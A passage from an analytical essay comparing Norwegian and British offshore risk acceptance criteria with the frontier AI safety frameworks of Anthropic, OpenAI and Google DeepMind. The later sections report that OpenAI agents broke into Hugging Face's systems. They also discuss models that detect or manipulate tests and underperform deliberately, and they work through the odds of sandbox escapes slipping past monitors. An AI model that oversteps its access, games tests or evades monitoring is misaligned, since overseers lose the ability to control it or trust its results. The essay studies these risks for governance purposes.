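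Abrahamsen and Aven also reach a conditional conclusion, that the authorities should set risk acceptance criteria if a country is going to use them. They cite Britain as an example. HSE did set the limit for workers, but it left most of the other criteria to companies.

### Testing the assumptions

The argument is weaker if the company has to pay for the harm it causes to others. If the company in the example were liable for the full £3 billion, it would prefer the enhanced measures, as society does. But a company cannot pay more than it has, so liability does less to align a small company's interests with society's than a large one's. A small operator that could lose at most £400 million before going bankrupt would choose the basic measures, because its total would be £2.6 million a year with them and £2.8 million with the standard ones.

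Reputation can also give companies a reason to be careful. Vinnem thinks a serious blowout in the far north could lead politicians to restrict the Norwegian oil industry severely, or even close it within a few years. The industry as a whole therefore has a strong interest in strict environmental limits there, yet companies have not proposed them, possibly because most of the damage would fall on their competitors. If closure cost the industry £20 billion, a company with a tenth of the business would lose £2 billion.

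The duty to reduce risk below the limit matters more. Suppose the company has to adopt each higher level of safety unless the extra cost is more than six times the benefit, the ratio behind the £6 million that British companies typically used. Moving from standard to enhanced measures costs £2 million a year and prevents £1 million of the company's expected losses. The ratio is two, so the company must make the move. Moving to the maximum costs another £4 million and prevents another £0.5 million of its losses. The ratio is eight, so the company can stop at the enhanced measures, which are the best level for society. If it also counted other people's losses, it would have to go on to the maximum.

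If ALARP works as intended, it may hardly matter who sets the limit, so the case for official limits is strongest where ALARP has failed. Abrahamsen and colleagues found that it did not work well in practice. Someone first has to propose an improvement, and a company with little interest in spending more on safety may not look very hard for one. The researchers think this reflects a basic conflict over how to balance safety against cost, which a more mature industry would not necessarily resolve.

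The authorities also need enough information to set a good limit. If they allowed only 0.5 accidents in 1,000 years, the total cost to society in the example would be £9.5 million a year, more than the £8 million under the company's own choice. A limit of one accident in 1,000 years would be best for this platform but not necessarily for an older one. If the enhanced measures cost £9 million a year on an older platform, the total cost to society would be £12 million, compared with £8 million for the standard measures.

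Abrahamsen and colleagues therefore expect the authorities to choose fairly weak limits too, because the authorities cannot foresee what strict limits would require. The British limit for workers fits this prediction, since HSE based it on about the highest risk that workers already accepted. Norway's limit of 1 in 10,000 for main safety functions is a counterexample, because it affects how companies build platforms. It limits damage to specific parts of the platform, and designers can meet it by moving an escape route or strengthening a wall.

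### Doing without fixed limits

Aven and Vinnem proposed in 2005 that offshore companies could manage risk without a preset upper limit. They would compare alternatives and judge their cost-effectiveness in a broad sense. This would bring Norway closer to the British use of ALARP, although Aven and Vinnem did not propose copying it directly.

This approach is based on the idea that people accept a risk only as part of a decision that also brings some benefit, as Vatn argues, following earlier work by Fischhoff and others. Whether they should accept that decision depends on the alternatives, which a fixed limit ignores.

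Suppose a company has a limit of FAR 10 and is planning a platform with 100 people always aboard. One design has a FAR of 10.5. Another has a FAR of 9.5 but costs £50 million more. The second design would prevent 0.18 deaths over 20 years, at about £285 million per death prevented. The company must choose it to meet the limit, even if the same money would save many more lives elsewhere. Abrahamsen and colleagues warn that a company with a fixed budget may cut other safety work to meet such a limit, making people less safe overall.

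If the two designs had FARs of 3 and 1 instead, both would easily meet the limit. The safer one would prevent 0.35 deaths over 20 years, and if it cost only £2 million more, the company would pay £5.7 million per death prevented. A company that only checked the limit, without comparing the designs, could miss this cheap improvement.

Without a limit, however, a company that minimises total deaths for a given budget could leave some workers at very high risk because they are expensive to protect. Vatn suggests giving extra weight to the most exposed group in the comparison. He also keeps a limit as a constraint and wants companies to make explicit trade-offs below it. He thought companies paid too much attention to the limits and too little to these trade-offs.

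### Whether a probability can show how little analysts know

Abrahamsen and colleagues also object to numerical limits because a probability can hide how little the analysts know. In an invented example, two designs each have a calculated risk of losing a main safety function of 0.8 in 10,000 a year. The first estimate draws on 30 years of experience with similar platforms, while the second depends on one engineer's guess about a new kind of equipment. Both designs meet the limit of 1 in 10,000, but the company has much less reason to trust the second figure.

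Vatn takes a different view of uncertainty. He would average all the possible values, giving each a weight according to how plausible the analyst finds it:

*probability to compare with the limit = ∫ p π(p) dp*

Here *p* is a possible value of the probability and *π(p)* is its weight. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the probability of a fatal explosion is 0.5 in 1,000 a year and a 20 per cent chance that it is 2 in 1,000. The average is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 in 1,000. Vatn would count this as meeting a limit of 1 in 1,000, even though the analyst sees a 20 per cent chance that the probability exceeds the limit.

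This is a consistent way to make a decision if the analyst has considered the right possibilities and given them sensible weights. Abrahamsen and colleagues worry more about what the analyst has overlooked. They think numerical limits are useful only when knowledge is fairly strong. For very familiar designs, companies can rely on recognised solutions, as in the RISP project. For very new ones, they should try to learn more and make the platform robust enough to cope with events that nobody predicted.

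They also suggest a criterion without a number. The company would have to argue that its risk was no higher than the level already established in the industry, taking account of probabilities, safety barriers, the strength of its knowledge and how well the platform could cope with surprises. To improve safety, it would first adopt any inexpensive measure. It would then adopt measures that passed a cost-benefit analysis, if the uncertainties were small enough for the analysis to be meaningful. Finally, it would consider measures that made the platform more robust but had failed the analysis or were unsuitable for it.

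This approach covers more of what matters, but it is harder to check than a numerical limit because experts can argue at length about whether a platform is robust enough.

Vinnem thinks Abrahamsen and colleagues dismiss numbers too easily. New designs often combine familiar components for which data exist, and companies usually test new technology before using it. Companies can also allow for uncertainty with cautious assumptions or a wider margin below the limit. Comparisons between designs are still useful because many errors cancel.

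### Why Vinnem now opposes dropping the limits

By 2021 Vinnem advised against the kind of system that he and Aven had proposed. He explained that their proposal dated from before smaller companies and falling oil prices had made the industry more concerned with costs. Norway's general duties to reduce risk and keep improving had little influence even with limits in place, and he saw no reason to expect them to work better without limits.

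He was particularly worried that reverse ALARP, the use of cost-benefit analysis to leave out accepted protection, might become more common if the regulator dropped the limits. But some companies were already doing this with limits in place, and a limit as loose as FAR 10 does little to prevent it. Reverse ALARP is therefore a stronger reason to tighten the limits than to keep them as they are.

Vinnem's argument about the regulator is stronger. Without numerical limits, the regulator would have to judge each case separately. Companies would find it harder to predict its decisions, and it would be harder for the regulator to treat them equally. The regulator would also need a lot of expertise to show where a company's overall assessment went wrong. Vinnem thought this would make manipulation easier, and mentioned a few decisions that companies had presented as based on risk but had probably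 made for financial reasons.

There was also a political problem. A government white paper in 2018 and an investigation by Norway's Auditor General in 2019 had both called on the regulator to act more firmly. Vinnem expected people to see the removal of such a long-standing rule as a retreat, however the regulator explained it.

Britain's experience does not show that Norway could safely do without limits. Vinnem thinks the British system works reasonably well, but he points out that British courts have given ALARP a firmer legal basis than it has in Norway. Britain also requires fuller records and has an upper limit on individual risk.

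### The Norwegian regulator's review

In 2013 an expert group that included Vinnem reported to the Norwegian labour ministry on offshore safety regulation and asked whether major accident risk was the system's "Achilles' heel". Neither the regulations nor the regulator's practice provided for explicit approval of companies' risk analyses, and the group thought this should be reconsidered. It recommended adjusting the regulations to put much more weight on how companies used risk acceptance criteria, risk analysis and risk reduction, and warned that the regulator might need more staff and expertise.

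According to Vinnem, the regulator took no concrete step towards changing the rules on criteria until it commissioned the 2020 evaluation. In the meantime it worked on other parts of risk management. For example, it issued guidance on safety barriers and changed its definition of risk in 2015 to emphasise uncertainty.

In 2020, Abrahamsen and colleagues described three options for the regulator: stop requiring criteria, set a few itself, or keep the present system and improve it. They considered the last the most interesting in practice and the least risky to introduce, but said a firm recommendation would require much more work. If the regulator kept the present system, they wanted it to consider making companies justify their criteria and to review which ones it should set itself. They also pointed out that companies might keep using their old limits even if the regulator stopped requiring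 them.

Vinnem's reply in 2021 ranked four options:

1. Extend the regulations so that the regulator controls the level of the companies' limits.
2. Keep the regulations but supervise the limits more strictly.
3. Keep only the regulator's design criteria, such as 1 in 10,000 for main safety functions.
4. Drop the limits and rely on ALARP, which he advised against.

He suggested putting his first choice into practice through the development plan, which an operator must get approved before it develops a field. Vinnem describes this plan as the only document in the process that the authorities formally approve. The operator would include its limits in the plan, justify them and explain how it would update them over the platform's life. It would still propose the figures itself, but it would not get approval if the regulator thought them too weak, so it would have a strong reason to propose strict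 ones.

This would depend on the regulator examining the plans closely. Vinnem found that its comments on two earlier projects were very short and did not mention important uncertainties that emerged later. His second choice would be much quicker, since the regulator could change its supervision in a few months, while new regulations would probably take several years. But it would have a weaker legal basis.

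In 2023, Aven and colleagues compared the three systems from 2020 with Vinnem's extended regulations. The table gives their main findings.

| Option | Who sets the limits | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General goals for risk management | Companies, if they want limits | Flexible, and suits new designs | Depends on skill and good intentions, and decisions are harder to follow |
| Intermediate solution | The regulator sets some, and companies may add others | Generally between the options above and below | Generally between the options above and below |
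| Present system with improvements | Mostly companies, which must justify them | Familiar and fairly transparent, with few changes to the rules | Tends to freeze safety at its present level |
| Stricter requirements | Companies, at a level the regulator specifies and tightens over time | Encourages improvement, especially in familiar designs | May become a game with numbers, and is hard to apply to new designs |

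Aven and colleagues judged each option on attributes such as continuous improvement, transparency and the expertise it required, using four practical cases that ranged from choosing an unattended platform to planning a maintenance job. No option was clearly best. They did not rank the options overall because the ranking would depend on how much weight each reader gave each attribute.

Whether operators or authorities should set the criteria depends partly on how far companies can be trusted to improve safety. Strict limits may unnecessarily restrict companies that really want to improve, but the regulator has more reason to impose them if many companies will do as little as possible. The choice also depends on whether the regulations are mainly meant to bring the worst companies up to a minimum or to encourage the best to go further. Stricter limits might help with the first aim but draw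 money away from new ideas that could help with the second.

The comparison rests on the team's judgement, and three of its four members had also worked on the 2020 evaluation. The team acknowledged that another could reach different conclusions. A team that thought analysts could measure risk objectively and precisely would have scored the stricter option higher.

Havtil, as the regulator is now called, says the 2023 report is part of the basis for its further work on criteria, including how to word the requirements. It did not choose between the four options when it presented the report. The version of Section 9 of the Management Regulations published under Havtil's new name still requires operators to set their own criteria, so it adopts neither of the first two options in the table.

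Vinnem had expected companies to complete many new projects before 2030 because of temporary tax incentives, and very few after that. He therefore advised the regulator to test small adjustments first and avoid major changes before 2030, partly because it would be odd to overhaul a system more than 30 years old just before what might be the last big projects.

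## Comparison with risk frameworks written by AI developers

Norwegian regulation requires oil companies to set their own risk limits, while AI developers began doing something similar without being required to. In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted comparable documents. In these documents, called frontier AI frameworks, each developer states which severe risks from its most capable models it will assess, at what levels of risk it will act, and how.

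*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research group METR, compares 12 companies' policies. All 12 cover accountability and policy updates, but only eight include conditions for halting development plans. The companies agree more on what a policy should contain than on when to stop development, whereas nearly all Norwegian operators chose the same number for their risk acceptance criterion.

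### Thresholds for action

Offshore criteria are mostly frequencies or probabilities of harm. AI developers rely on capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has four:

- The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
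- It can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop new weapons of this kind.
- People rely on it so heavily, and give it so much access to sensitive assets, that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- It can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams in fields such as AI itself.

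The last threshold is the most numerical. Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles its pace and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency together normally improve ninefold in a year, so at double the pace they would improve 81-fold (9 × 9).

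OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, with thresholds called High and Critical. OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. It has three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. A model reaches the top cyber tier if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI has not yet settled on tiers for harmful manipulation, such as election interference.

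Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without additional safeguards. The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), was published in April and introduces Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains, according to a note added to the company's earlier announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025). The previous version has a section headed "Summary of Risk Acceptance Criteria".

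Capability thresholds and offshore limits share vocabulary but serve different purposes. A platform above the limit is too dangerous to run as it is, whereas a company can release a model above a capability threshold once stronger safeguards are in place. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that the company's model Astra was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and described the safeguards it required.

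The company therefore needs another test of whether the safeguards are good enough, and the frameworks define this test only vaguely. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. OpenAI requires the remaining risk to be within "acceptable levels", and Google DeepMind makes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". None of the three seems to have published a maximum tolerable probability of catastrophe.

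Suppose a company's safeguards block 99.9 per cent of attempts to get help with a weapon. One reviewer might call this a strong argument for safety, while another might reply that 10,000 attempts would still produce ten successes. Neither is wrong if the company has not stated the level of assurance it requires. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar complaint about the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework. It argues that OpenAI had not committed itself to much, because the sections on safeguards generally did not specify a level of assurance.

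### What the laws require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to the Norwegian rule. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Under the Code, signatories should define measurable risk tiers, mainly in terms of model capabilities, and explain how they use these tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. METR (2025) based an example framework mainly on the Code. The framework divides risk assessment into identifying, analysing and accepting risks.

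OpenAI follows this pattern in its governance framework. It adds a safety margin by treating a model as having crossed a threshold if OpenAI can't rule this out. It also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what might make that reasoning fail. Like operators in Norway, the company must have criteria but chooses how strict they are.

California's SB 53 puts more weight on disclosure. According to Anthropic, developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The compliance company Secure Privacy says this duty applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and that the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue line, the maximum fine for one violation would be about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within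 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

OpenAI's legal definition of severe harm includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. Like the British definition of a major accident, it specifies which accidents a company must consider but sets no limit on their probability, so it covers such an incident whether the chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

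New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also requires developers to create and publish frameworks for catastrophic risk, according to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of version 3.0 of its policy.

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it pointed out that developers would face monetary penalties for failing to keep the commitments in their frameworks. The 1992 offshore Regulations likewise made it an offence to depart from the procedures in an accepted safety case. But HSE had to be satisfied with the safety case first, whereas a framework doesn't need California's approval. A developer can therefore reduce its risk of penalties by promising less.

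Anthropic and OpenAI also keep their legal documents separate from their voluntary ones. OpenAI uses the Preparedness Framework to describe its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. It is less clear that the penalties would apply to a promise made only in a voluntary document.

### Who accepts a framework or a model

No American or European authority has to accept these documents before a company trains or deploys a model.

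Anthropic's Risk Reports are the nearest equivalent to an offshore safety case, because they describe the models' capabilities, the safeguards and the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, approve them. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months, so it can release a model between reports. If the new model is significantly more capable than those already assessed, the company publishes a separate analysis.

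Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally receive a Risk Report after it has been approved. They must approve the report themselves if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

Anthropic must get an outside review if a report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and its public version leaves out important information. The Trust can also ask for a review, and it approves the choice of reviewers. Reviewers may publish their disagreements, but they cannot block a model.

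OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. At Google DeepMind, an internal body must approve a safety case before broad deployment, according to ConductAtlas' unsigned summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes an earlier version of the framework that named several such bodies, including the AGI Safety Council. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found the update an improvement overall but criticised its thin governance section and limited accountability to outsiders.

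The table compares these arrangements with the British offshore regime.

| Question | British offshore regime | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criterion? | The operator, except for the refuge | The developer |
| Who accepts it? | HSE accepts the whole safety case | The developer's own managers or board |
| What is the legal effect? | An installation may not operate without acceptance, and breaking the procedures in the case is an offence | Some laws require a published framework and penalise a company that breaks it, but no official acceptance is necessary |
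| Was there a benchmark? | Yes, for refuge failure and individual risk | No common figure for acceptable risk |
| What does the company measure? | Frequency of refuge failure and risk of death | Model capabilities, behaviour and the strength of safeguards |
| What failure data exist? | Records of leaks and equipment failures, but few major accidents | Test results and incidents, but no series of catastrophes from which to calculate a rate |
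| Who bears the risk? | Mainly the people aboard | Potentially anyone |
| What does the public see? | Little, because safety cases are confidential | Frameworks and redacted reports |

The AI companies are more open, since outsiders can read Anthropic's thresholds and compare versions. But Anthropic narrowed access inside the company in July 2026. It had promised unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, and now promises them to at least 200 employees. The rest receive a version with minimal redactions.

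In June 2026, Anthropic proposed giving government a role closer to HSE's, with developers answering to an agency that has authority to act on the results of safety tests (Anthropic, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes this authority as a power to block deployments. Such a power is weaker than a duty on companies to wait for acceptance, because the agency has to notice a problem and act before the company goes ahead.

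### Why the offshore limits do not fit

Who bears the risk also affects which measure makes sense. HSE's limit on the risk to a member of the public is 1 in 10,000 a year, but a limit of this kind would be of little use for judging AI catastrophes. If an accident involving AI killed 800,000 people once every ten years in a world of 8 billion, the average person's annual risk would be 80,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000, or 1 in 100,000. This is a tenth of HSE's limit, but hardly anyone would consider such accidents acceptable.

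A risk limit for AI would need to cover societal risk. Offshore, the frequency of refuge failure is a rough measure of that risk, but no single part of an AI system has the same role as the refuge.

The expected-utility argument for official limits is also stronger when most of the victims are outsiders, because an AI developer might bear only a tiny share of the harm from an epidemic that its model helped someone start.

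### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Unlike any offshore operator on record, Anthropic has publicly weakened one of its main commitments.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before models reached the next level.

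Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic said it could not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It gave three main reasons:

1. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that it was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models appeared before such studies finished.
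2. Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
3. Some future safeguards might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which considered security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat their purpose. Norwegian operators have roughly that kind of loose standard, since their risk limit is far above their actual risk. Anthropic's choice was at least easier for outsiders to see than the operators' choice.

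The company also argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe if developers with weaker safeguards carried on. In a hypothetical case, five developers each create an independent 1 per cent chance of catastrophe a year, which gives a combined chance of about 4.9 per cent. If one stops, this falls to about 3.9 per cent, though it might rise again if the others take over its customers and take more risks. But all five can make this argument, and if they all continue because of it, the combined chance stays at about 4.9 per cent.

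This differs from the offshore industry, where one operator's poor refuge does not usually endanger people on another operator's platform. The difference still does not excuse an AI company from taking cheap safety measures. Under ALARP, an operator has to make a reasonable improvement whatever its competitors do.

Anthropic kept some conditional commitments to delay. If it has a significant lead with a model above the automated-research threshold, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay as necessary to match them. Both commitments depend on evidence about competitors that Anthropic may not have. It can also pause in other circumstances.

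GovAI was concerned that Anthropic would still be reporting on itself and that other developers might weaken their own commitments in response, although it also saw a case that the change was honest. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped METR devise such policies in 2023, describes another possible drawback. The policies were originally meant, in part, to make companies work urgently on safeguards by declaring certain models unsafe to train without them. A public goal that the company may miss puts less pressure on it than a condition for training the next model.

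Anthropic thinks the old policy did have this effect. The company developed better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content to meet its own requirements, and activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025. It now relies partly on published goals and will grade its own progress against them.

The argument from competition explains why Anthropic gave up the commitment better than the uncertainty about tests does. Anthropic had already handled unclear cases by applying the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but it had difficulty using ambiguous results to persuade other companies and governments.

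Earlier changes were smaller but more like the offshore problem of adjusting a criterion after failing to meet it. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) disclosed on its policy updates page that it had finished one set of tests three days after a three-month deadline. Its new policy extended the interval to six months, which Anthropic said would prevent rushed work. The policy also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer because Anthropic could not measure it confidently with its methods.

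Offshore limits stayed the same for decades, but AI developers' thresholds are still changing. Anthropic revised its framework four times between April and July 2026, and its automated-research threshold has proved hard to define. In the latest revision, it clarified that the threshold is not met if AI tools merely keep progress at its usual pace. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress but AI tools kept it at normal, the threshold would not be met, even though the rate was double what it would have been without AI. Anthropic excludes such cases because it wants to detect progress that is likely to keep accelerating.

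### OpenAI's move towards safety cases

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had since begun revising its Preparedness Framework. Extra monitoring added about 20 per cent to OpenAI's computing costs.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. OpenAI called a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and doubted that AI cases could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings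 unexpected complexity.

An offshore inspector would recognise some features of the proposal. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and each would have a veto, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Managers responsible for a training run would also be accountable for its safety case, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time, the run would stop automatically.

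The guidelines also include technical measures. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes tamper-proof records of agents' actions and limits on how often models may recognise that they are being tested. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models.

By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and from internal use to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes training frontier models without live internet access. It says the company has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

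Offshore operators had to submit their safety cases to people outside the company who could reject them. At OpenAI, the people with that power work for the company or sit on its parent foundation's board. A manager with a veto may know the model better than an outside inspector, but may also depend on the project for a bonus or promotion. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi did not know whether the proposal would be enough, but thought that fully implementing it would be a great improvement. He also reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to form a joint standards body by early 2027.

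Such a body could provide the benchmark that AI developers lack. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI has called for international standards with "agreed-upon baselines" for safeguards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a later proposal in which OpenAI's leaders suggested shared limits on capability. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models exceeded each limit. OpenAI's leaders did not specify who would enforce the limits.

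OpenAI favours basing limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and better predictions lower the figure. But OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that companies' results are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures. Two companies could therefore meet the same limit with models of quite different ability, much as two operators could meet the same refuge benchmark with different definitions of failure.

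### Can a safety case work without accident frequencies?

Researchers had recommended safety cases for AI before OpenAI's proposal. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues for borrowing the method from other industries so that developers can explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) reconsider how AI researchers use the method in light of its history in safety-critical industries. No published study seems to draw specifically on offshore risk criteria, and none seems to reject the whole comparison.

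The main objection is that AI has no equivalent of the leak and ignition frequencies used to estimate individual risk and refuge failure. The absence of catastrophes so far is weak evidence that they are rare, because even if they happened on average once in 20 years, there would be an 86 per cent chance of none in the three years after Anthropic published its first policy. Developers also release new models every few months, so evidence about one model may not apply to its successor.

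Operators can make a safety case without calculating how often an accident will happen. HSE never asked for full quantitative risk assessment of every hazard, and Norwegian designers can now use proven solutions for familiar platforms. Similarly, an AI developer can argue that a model is unable to cause the harm, that controls would prevent it, or that the model has no tendency to try. Anthropic expects early arguments about sabotage to rely mainly on a model's limited abilities, and later ones to add monitoring, restricted access and evidence about the model's behaviour.

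The argument from inability is the simplest, but it stops working as models improve. By February 2026, Anthropic could no longer rely on it for biological knowledge. The same month, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective.

When a safety argument rests on an AI model's behaviour, a good test result could mean either that the model is safe or that it recognised the test. Offshore engineers do not face this problem, because a fire wall performs the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. Anthropic warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, and OpenAI's lowest tier for loss of control already includes models that may deliberately underperform when instructed.

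Controls are easier to measure. A company can test how often a model escapes from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and how often a monitor misses the attempt. Suppose the sandbox fails in one attempt in 100 and the monitor misses one attempt in 20. If the failures are independent, one attempt in 2,000 gets past both. But the attempts that defeat the sandbox may also be harder to detect. If the monitor misses half of them, one attempt in 200 succeeds. Offshore analysts similarly overlook a correlation when they average ignition probabilities over large and small leaks.

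To estimate the probability of catastrophe, the company would also need to know how often models try to escape and what they do afterwards, even if the figure of one in 200 were correct. In a set of outline safety cases, Anthropic's alignment researchers thought a mathematical guarantee of safety was probably infeasible, but they wanted a clear argument that others could check, ideally one that put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

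The offshore industry keeps shared records of leaks. AI companies also have smaller failures they could count, such as escapes, unauthorised actions and missed alerts. The National Law Review advises companies covered by SB 53 to set up procedures for reporting critical incidents within the legal deadlines. If developers used the same definitions and also shared reports of less serious incidents, they could begin to estimate how often particular controls fail, although they would need to recheck the rates for each new model.
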